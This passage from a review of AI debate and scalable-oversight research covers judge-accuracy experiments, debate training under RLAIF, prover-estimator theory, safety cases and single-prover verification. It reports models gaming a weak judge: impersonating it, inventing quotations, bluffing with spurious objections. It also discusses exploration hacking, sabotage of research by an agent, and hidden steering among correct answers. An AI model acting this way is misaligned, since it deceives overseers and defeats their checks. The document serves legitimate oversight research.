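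More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, as the central claim predicts. With debate, AI judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. But these judges could not read the story, so debaters could supply missing facts by quoting it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can read the story too.

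Khan and colleagues selected good arguments without training the debaters to produce them. Arnesen, Rein and Michael did train a debater, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Their model debated itself about similar stories, defending the wrong answer half the time, and learned from which arguments won. The judge became about four percentage points more accurate. Training a model to persuade a judge without an opponent brought no such gain, so the improvement seems to depend on having one. However, the researchers in both studies chose which answer each debater defended, so neither study could show a debater learning to choose the true one.

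*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* summarises two experiments from 2026 that gave mixed results. Gould and colleagues imitated training by generating many arguments and keeping the best. Adding a critic made the judge's decisions more accurate, but improving the critic through self-play added little. Wells and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems while a critic argued against its solutions before a weaker judge. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic also learned to win with spurious objections.

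All these debates are shorter than the ones the theory describes. People can debate for hours and exchange hundreds of points, but Irving said in June 2026 that models cannot sustain adversarial reasoning for more than a couple of turns, because their accuracy decays and the exchange "just gets a few steps and then falls apart". Even slow decay would matter in recursive debate. If Alice handles each level correctly 90% of the time, she gets through four levels without an error 66% of the time and ten levels 35% of the time.

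*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* similarly reports that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge, because a single critique provided nearly all the benefit. Irving does not expect superintelligent models to have this weakness, and he takes it as a sign that current experiments do not yet test the systems for which people would most need debate.

### A training run before a weaker judge

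*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* comes closer to the 2018 proposal because its debater chooses its own answer. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. The researchers trained a model on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students. The model wrote a solution in the role of Alice and a short critique in the role of Bob. A smaller model, kept fixed during training, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six votes went to Alice, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25.

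In the debate training, the researchers used the answer key only to measure accuracy. For comparison, they also trained Alice without Bob, and trained her with the answer key as the reward.

| What decides Alice's reward | Her best accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy falls |
| The judge after reading Bob's critique | 74.7% | Accuracy stays near its peak |
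| The answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. She was doing this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete. The judge's reviews shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell.

Bob's critiques closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. Their effect on later training matters more in practice, because a trainer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and so doesn't know when to stop.

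Alice became more accurate, but Bob did not become more honest. His instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often conceded. Later he rarely conceded and began quibbling about the wording of the problems. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, Bob invented quotations and accused Alice of misreading the question, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply recovered much of the lost accuracy, though she resorted to capital letters and accusations.

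The payoffs explain Bob's behaviour. When Alice is right, he gains nothing by admitting it, so he may as well bluff. In 2018, Irving and colleagues hoped that both debaters would tell the truth at equilibrium, but this game gives only Alice a reason to do so. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved, however, that under the prover-estimator rules Bob minimises his losses against an honest Alice by being honest himself.

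Sharing weights also failed to keep the two roles in balance. In early trials without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing long critiques, because the judge was biased towards length. The researchers think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. They limited critiques to 150 words. This worked, but it can also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle error. Carro and colleagues, reviewing this research in October 2026, still described exploitation of the judge as an open challenge.

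In a separate test, the researchers used the answer key to reward Bob. He learned to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones, but made only slow progress when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the right verdict. The task may partly explain this, because the judge had to rule on Alice's final answer, which could be right even if Bob had found a flaw in her reasoning. To be certain of the verdict, the judge would have to solve the problem, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

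The researchers also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. She obeyed at first, though she sometimes gave herself away with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then taught her to ignore the instruction, and her accuracy reached about the same peak as before, so the reward can override a prompt. A dishonest habit from earlier training might be harder to remove, but the experiment did not test that.

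### Would honest debaters forget how to expose lies?

Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that honest debaters would lose the skill of exposing lies, so lying would win again and training would cycle between honest and dishonest play. The trainer might then stop at a point where Alice, one of the two debaters, happens to be dishonest.

A steady win rate does not rule this out, because both debaters may be changing at the same pace. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* therefore tested each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. If the debaters were cycling, newer versions would keep beating older opponents without either debater improving overall. Newer versions of Alice did better until training was about 40% complete, and newer versions of Bob until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and the paper found no clear cycles.

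This is reassuring about that experiment, but it hardly tests the 2018 worry, because the danger should be greatest when Alice is almost always right. Even at her best, Alice got about a quarter of new problems wrong, so Bob had plenty of real errors to practise on.

### Why Bob should learn faster than Alice

The prover-estimator theorem relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player leads and the other follows. The leader commits to a strategy, and the follower sees it and chooses the best reply. The leader therefore looks for the strategy that does best against the best reply to it. If V(A, B) is Alice's average reward when she plays strategy A and Bob plays strategy B, an Alice who leads is looking for

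max over A of (min over B of V(A, B))

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who shows their hand first loses. A dishonest Alice is in a similar position, because Bob can adapt to whatever trick she commits to. An honest Alice with stable arguments can safely commit first, because she has a strategy that guarantees her a minimum reward whatever Bob does.

Bob has to follow Alice because the soundness proof builds his strategy from repeated calls to hers, which works only once hers is fixed. In real training, both debaters change gradually, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend making several updates to Bob for every update to Alice.

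Suppose Alice has started hiding mistakes in calls to outside libraries, and Bob has not yet learned to doubt those calls. If her next update comes from debates against this Bob, training rewards the trick. But if Bob first practises against her until his probabilities account for the trick, she gets no reward for it, so her next update no longer encourages it.

This advice conflicts with the simplest way of giving the debaters the same knowledge. In the mathematics experiment, both debaters used the same weights, and about half of each training batch went to each role. Any update to Bob therefore also changed Alice. Trainers could use separate weights to keep Alice fixed while Bob catches up, but this would double the memory required, and the debaters might come to know different things. Keeping Bob fixed would not solve the problem either, because in preliminary trials, training with a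 fixed critic went no better than training without one.

Buhl and colleagues cite one reason to think training can find a Stackelberg equilibrium. An algorithm can find the equilibrium quickly when a game is small enough to list every strategy in a table. They call this weak evidence, because nobody can list all the strategies of a neural network.

No published experiment appears to have trained language models under the full prover-estimator rules. Guan and Hou came closest, but their agents settled into degenerate strategies. It therefore remains untested whether trained models with honest, stable arguments earn the promised reward, whether obfuscated arguments earn them almost nothing, and whether extra updates for Bob make Alice more honest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest starting with a simple experiment in which two language models read an argument step by step and the experimenter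 compares the probabilities they give to each step being true.

### What debate contributes to a safety case

A safety case is a developer's reasons and evidence for thinking that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Jacob Pfau, a researcher on UK AISI's alignment team, described the team's approach as a middle way between relying on tests and proving that a model always behaves safely. He explained in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* that theory should show that debaters are honest at equilibrium, and measurements should show that training has reached such an equilibrium.

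Buhl and colleagues applied this approach to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent runs for about 12 hours in an offline data centre, doing work that would take a person one or two weeks, and returns something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main fear is that the agent will sabotage the research, for example by faking results. The argument rests on four claims, and debate can supply only part of the support for them.

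| Claim | What debate supplies | What must come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium | A proof that debaters with realistic computing power can play such an equilibrium | Evidence that training finds it and that the models have not held back |
| At such an equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small share of cases | Rules that reward correct answers | Human judgements without large systematic errors |
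| That share stays small while the agent is in use | The reward for further training | Continued training, with updates often enough to prevent drift |
| The remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm | Checks on the finished paper | Security, regular resets and an analysis of possible attacks |

The authors' main worry about the training claim is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training cannot reinforce it. For instance, both debaters might keep quiet about a strong counterargument that they don't want people to know. Their rewards would then level off, much as they would at an equilibrium.

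One proposed check is to hold Alice fixed and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she was not holding back, provided Bob was trying to beat her. Buhl and colleagues say they do not yet know how to get robust guarantees of this kind.

A model that was honest in training might also behave differently in use. So in the sketch, debates evaluate all the agent's answers and actions, and the company regularly retrains the agent on the results. The finished paper must pass several debates in a row. If a false paper had a 20% chance of passing each one, it would pass five independent debates only 0.03% of the time. But a false paper that exploits a blind spot in the judge may pass all five.

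The claim about harm depends on how many wrong actions a disaster would take. If the agent takes 10,000 actions in one run and at most 1% are wrong, it has up to 100 wrong actions to use for sabotage. Buhl and colleagues assume the agent chooses its errors to do as much damage as possible, so the company has to show that sabotage would take many more than 100. A low error rate is not enough if a single action could cause the disaster.

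They do not think anyone can make a strong safety argument along these lines with current techniques. They also describe good human input as one of the most challenging parts.

### Correct answers that still do harm

An agent that never gives a wrong answer could still do harm, because many questions have several right answers and the agent can choose among them. In *Unexploitable search* (2025), Pfau and Irving describe a laboratory that asks an AI which experiments to run next. Every suggestion is sound, but the AI systematically leaves out things the researchers have overlooked. An AI that writes software might likewise choose working designs that make a later attack easier. The small shifts in probability that Holland and colleagues studied rely on the same kind of freedom to choose.

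Debate can deal with some of these cases. A commenter on the essay pointed out that if a person would recognise the omission once someone mentioned it, training can reward a critic for mentioning it. Debate has more trouble when even the best explanation would not help the person see the problem, or when the harm comes from many answers that each look innocent on their own.

One remedy is to make the AI choose at random among equally good answers, so that it cannot steer the outcome. Trainers can reward randomness directly, but a model might earn that reward by varying the variable names in its code while keeping the same dangerous design. Pfau and Irving instead propose a zero-sum game.

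1. Bob secretly chooses a rule that labels some outputs as evil.
2. Alice produces an output.
3. If the rule does not label her output as evil, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce a similar output that scores as well and that the rule does not label as evil.

Suppose there are ten equally good experiments to recommend. If Alice always recommends the same one, Bob can label that one and win every time. If she chooses at random, Bob catches her only 10% of the time with a rule that labels a single experiment. So with unlimited computing power, she spreads her choices evenly at equilibrium.

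Pfau and Irving then assume that every bad output has a good one near it that scores about as well. If so, at least half of Alice's outputs are good. That is a weak guarantee, and the commenter objected that the game could make things worse. Bob might choose a rule that labels the good outputs, so an Alice who would otherwise have produced good outputs would have to produce bad ones about half the time.

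An author replied that having to spread her choices would make it hard for Alice to pursue one hidden goal across many answers, and that most rules would have nothing to do with safety. The commenter preferred training the AI to stay close to what a person would have written.

It is also unclear whether the game works for players with limited computing power. One author proposed testing it on a model that has learned to write code with security flaws. If playing the game brought the rate of flaws back to normal quickly enough, he would be fairly confident that the method was useful.

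## Does the agenda need a second debater?

In every debate protocol so far, a second player gains when the first one loses. In 2026, two papers showed that a judge can sometimes check a powerful AI's answer without such an opponent. If their methods work widely enough, an opponent is only one way to reward an AI for honesty.

### What the opponent is for

Training two systems to be as convincing as possible sounds like training them to deceive. Irving and colleagues shared this worry, but their first attempts to address it seemed to make things worse. One was to give both systems a shared reward for honesty, but in practice this can reward only the appearance of honesty.

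Suppose each debater earns one point if the judge believes both of them, and nothing otherwise. Alice and Bob tell the same false story about Bali, the judge believes it, and each earns a point. If Bob exposes the story, they both lose their points, so the shared lie is an equilibrium. Now suppose they compete for a single point. Telling the same story earns them half a point each, while exposing it earns Bob the whole point. He has a reason to expose it even if he doesn't care about the truth, provided the judge can recognise a sound refutation.

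The same reasoning applies to attacks on the training system. If Alice hacked the software so that both debaters won every future debate, the game would no longer be zero-sum, and Bob would benefit too. Irving and colleagues pointed out that he could still win the current debate by exposing the attempt.

This argument requires opposed rewards, but not exactly two debaters. Irving and colleagues also considered using a new pair of debaters at every step, with a separate verdict on each pair. A debater at step seven would then have no reason to defend a lie that a different debater on the same side told at step two. But the judge would have to evaluate single statements in the middle of a debate, which can be harder than judging the whole debate, just as an amateur who can see who won a game of Go often can't tell which moves were mistakes.

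### Amplification

Amplification in its basic form has no opponent, because none of its parts is rewarded for catching another's mistakes. Irving and colleagues describe three trained parts: a questioner that splits a question into subquestions, an answerer that answers them, and a checker that combines the answers. The questioner and the checker learn by imitating people, and the answerer learns to give the combined answer directly.

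Debate and amplification correspond to two equivalent definitions of PSPACE. Debate corresponds to the definition through competitive games with a polynomial number of moves, and amplification to the one through procedures that call themselves to a polynomial depth. For example, suppose Alice and Bob take turns setting the 100 switches on a machine, and we want to know whether Alice can light its lamp whatever Bob does. A procedure can answer this question about a game by trying both settings of the next switch and calling itself on the remaining switches, to a depth of 100.

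In debate, two perfect players play the game once, and the winner settles the question. In amplification, the questioner asks whether Alice can win after turning the first switch on, and whether she can win after turning it off. One "yes" is enough because Alice chooses the setting, but both answers must be "yes" when Bob chooses. The questions continue until all the switches are set and the checker can trace the wiring. Nobody expands all 2^100 branches, because the answerer is supposed to have learned the answers to the subquestions.

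An adversary helps when good subquestions are hard to find. People planning a trip may forget about passports, so a questioner that imitates them may never ask about them. In a debate, an agent arguing against a trip to Bali looks for such problems because finding one can win the debate. Irving and colleagues saw this as an apparent advantage of debate when there are so many potentially relevant questions that choosing a revealing one takes superhuman skill.

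Debates can also be shallower than amplification. If a person can compare only two destinations at a time, amplification needs ten levels of comparisons to find the best of 1,024. In a debate, Alice names a destination and Bob names a better one if he can, so two statements are enough.

However, trainers can give amplification the same advantage by rewarding the questioner for exposing inconsistencies in the answers, so that the questioner does Bob's job. The reward for finding the error is what matters here, and either method can provide it.

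### A judge and a single prover

Debate needs two models with the right incentives and equal abilities, and one of them must be truthful. Chen and colleagues doubt that trainers can rely on the second debater, Bob. In July 2026, they asked what a judge could verify with only the first debater, Alice, even if she is free to lie.

In their model, Alice and the judge both have a short description of a computation that calls on human judgement. Alice carries out the whole computation in polynomial time. The judge, or verifier, does much less work and asks people far fewer questions.

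Chen and colleagues assume robustness in place of a second debater. A computation is ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the human answers can't change its result. Suppose a review of the research on caffeine needs 10,000 human judgements and is 10% robust. Alice then has to misreport more than 1,000 of them to reach a false conclusion. If an early lie changes which questions come later, only her wrong answers to the questions actually asked count towards this total.

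The simplest version of their protocol for general robust computations uses cryptography.

1. Alice lists every question and answer in the computation and sends the verifier a short fingerprint of the list. She can't feasibly change an entry later without the verifier noticing.
2. She uses an existing proof technique to show that she has a list that matches the fingerprint and leads to her conclusion. The verifier doesn't read the list.
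3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, and Alice reveals them.
4. A person answers those questions. If any answer differs from Alice's, the verifier rejects her conclusion.

In the caffeine example, the verifier checks 20 entries. If the conclusion is false, more than 10% of Alice's answers are wrong, so the chance that all 20 checks miss the wrong answers is less than 13%. With 44 checks, the chance is below 1%.

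This version is secure only against provers with limited computing power. The more general theorem needs no cryptography and holds even if Alice's computing power is unlimited. Suppose the computation has *d* levels of human questions, with each level depending on answers from earlier ones. To limit the chance of accepting a false result to 2^−σ, the verifier needs roughly

σ · d / ε

human judgements, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Alice first sends checksums of her answers at every level. She then proves the levels in reverse order, from the conclusion back to the first questions, and the checksums stop her from switching to a different set of answers on the way.

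The verifier's own computing time is less impressive, because part of it grows with the product of ε, the total number of human judgements and the depth of the computation. For a million judgements and 10% robustness (ε = 0.1), that product is 100,000 times the depth. A machine can do this work, but a judge in doubly efficient debate needs far less computing time.

Chen and colleagues also have a protocol that needs no robustness and only one oracle question. It works if the oracle is a polynomial of low degree. A database can be extended to such a polynomial, but human judgement can't.

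### Rewinding the prover

In October 2026, Guan and colleagues found a way to hold Alice to her answers that takes fewer resources. Alice is an AI model running on a machine the verifier controls, so the verifier can return her to an earlier state. After she has settled on her list, the verifier saves her state, asks about one entry, restores the saved state, and asks about another. She can't adjust an answer to fit the other questions because she doesn't remember them.

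This resembles cross-examination, in which Bob questions an earlier copy of Alice, except that the verifier asks the questions. The protection fails if Alice can leave herself notes in storage that the verifier doesn't rewind.

Rewinding replaces the cryptographic fingerprint. Guan and colleagues see this as an advantage partly because AI is putting the unproven assumptions behind cryptography under more scrutiny. They cite AI-discovered results, still under review, that would refute the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how long some logic problems take to solve. If correct, the results also lead to a faster attack on the mathematical problem behind elliptic-curve encryption.

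The verifier still has to process the description of the computation once. After that, its running time depends mainly on the length of the input and output and on 1/ε, rather than on the size of the computation.

Guan and colleagues measured how many verdicts the verifier needs from the kind of judge used in the 2018 digit experiment, a neural network that sees six pixels. The computation ran the network on many random sets of six pixels from one image and checked whether most of its verdicts favoured a given digit. The verifier needed about 76 verdicts, whether the full computation used 256 or 67 million. Its chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion.

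For the largest computations, the prover took about 60 times as long as running the computation directly. The experiment used honest provers and images chosen because the majority was secure, so it measures how much work it takes to check robust computations. It doesn't show how many real tasks are robust.

### What the judge gains and loses without Bob

The protocols ask for different amounts of human judgement, and they fail under different conditions.

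| Protocol | Human judgements | What it relies on to catch or deter lies | How much of the argument Alice must work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly efficient debate, if human answers don't vary | At most one | A Bob who can check every step | All of it |
| Prover-estimator debate | One per debate, over many debates | A Bob whose probabilities Alice can't beat | One path, plus the answers she needs to choose it |
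| Chen and colleagues, with cryptography | About 2/ε | Robustness and secure cryptography | All of it |
| Guan and colleagues | In proportion to 1/ε | Robustness and complete rewinding | All of it |

For a robust argument, Bob may add little. Suppose each claim is true if most of its three subclaims are true, and the argument splits this way over four levels. Alice says that all 81 claims at the bottom are true. If her main claim is false, at least 16 of the 81 must be false, so 11 random checks will find a false claim more than 90% of the time. Li and colleagues' protocol, which has a second player, needs the same number of debates for this argument. The advantage of recursive debate is that Alice doesn't have to write out the branches that nobody visits.

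The second debater, Bob, matters much more when one error decides the result. Chen and colleagues introduce the problem with a long legal contract. A single bad clause can make the whole contract unacceptable, so the verdict on it isn't robust. They suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority answer, may make many natural tasks robust.

Random checks wouldn't help much here. Suppose the contract has 1,000 passages and 100 people judge each one, giving 100,000 answers. Changing just 50 answers about one passage is enough to reverse the verdict, so the computation is less than 0.05% robust and the verifier would need more than 4,000 random checks. Having one person read every passage would take only 1,000 checks. A second debater who knows which clause is bad can point to it.

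A better single-prover protocol can't remove this limit for every computation. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such protocol can efficiently verify arbitrary computations with an oracle.

The verifier also needs the procedure in advance. It can check whether Alice followed the instructions for a caffeine review, but somebody has to write them first. In the debate about Alaska and Bali, the judge had no procedure that covered passports, and a debater brought them up because it helped her win. Chen and colleagues list tasks that people don't know how to do as an open problem. These are among the tasks for which trainers most want scalable oversight.

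Random checks have one advantage when human judges are biased. A lone prover can't choose which entries the verifier checks, so it can't steer the checks towards questions that people misjudge, as debaters can with an argument. Suppose people misjudge 4% of the questions in the caffeine review. Since the review tolerates 10% errors, it still reaches the right result, leaving a margin of about 6% for catching lies. But if people misjudge half the questions about caffeine, the procedure may give the wrong answer, and Alice will pass every check by reporting the procedure faithfully.

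### Would it still be debate?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that prover-estimator debate lacks the argument and counterargument of the 2018 proposal. Bob states probabilities and never explains why Alice is wrong, though the game is still zero-sum between them. UK AISI lists as an open problem how to restore counterarguments, and then cross-examination, without letting obfuscated arguments back in. Li and colleagues' protocol gives Bob even less to do, since he picks subclaims at random.

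One could conclude that the agenda aims to make truth easier to defend than falsehood, and that the number of models is a detail. The papers on single provers would then continue the same work, because in them an honest prover can always convince the verifier, a dishonest one almost never can, and people answer only a few questions. The history gives this view some support, since Irving and colleagues arrived at debate while trying to understand amplification and described ways to combine the two.

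The opposite view is that a programme without an opponent who is rewarded for exposing lies is no longer debate. Debate's central claim compares lying with refuting a lie, and a lone prover has nobody to refute her. Amplification depends on a different comparison, between lying and questioning a lie, and Irving and colleagues treated it as a separate proposal. Chen and colleagues likewise present their work as a way to avoid debate.

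The second view describes the programme better, because an opponent can help the judge in ways that random checks can't. If Bob knows where the flaw is, he can save the judge from searching a fragile argument, and he can raise considerations that no procedure mentioned. If neither player can find the flaw, random checks work without Bob when the argument is robust. When it is fragile, Li and colleagues' lower bound implies that Bob can't save the judge much work either.

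Scalable oversight does not need a second debater for robust, well-specified tasks. For other tasks, the case for debate depends on how often a capable opponent can identify what is wrong with a false answer.
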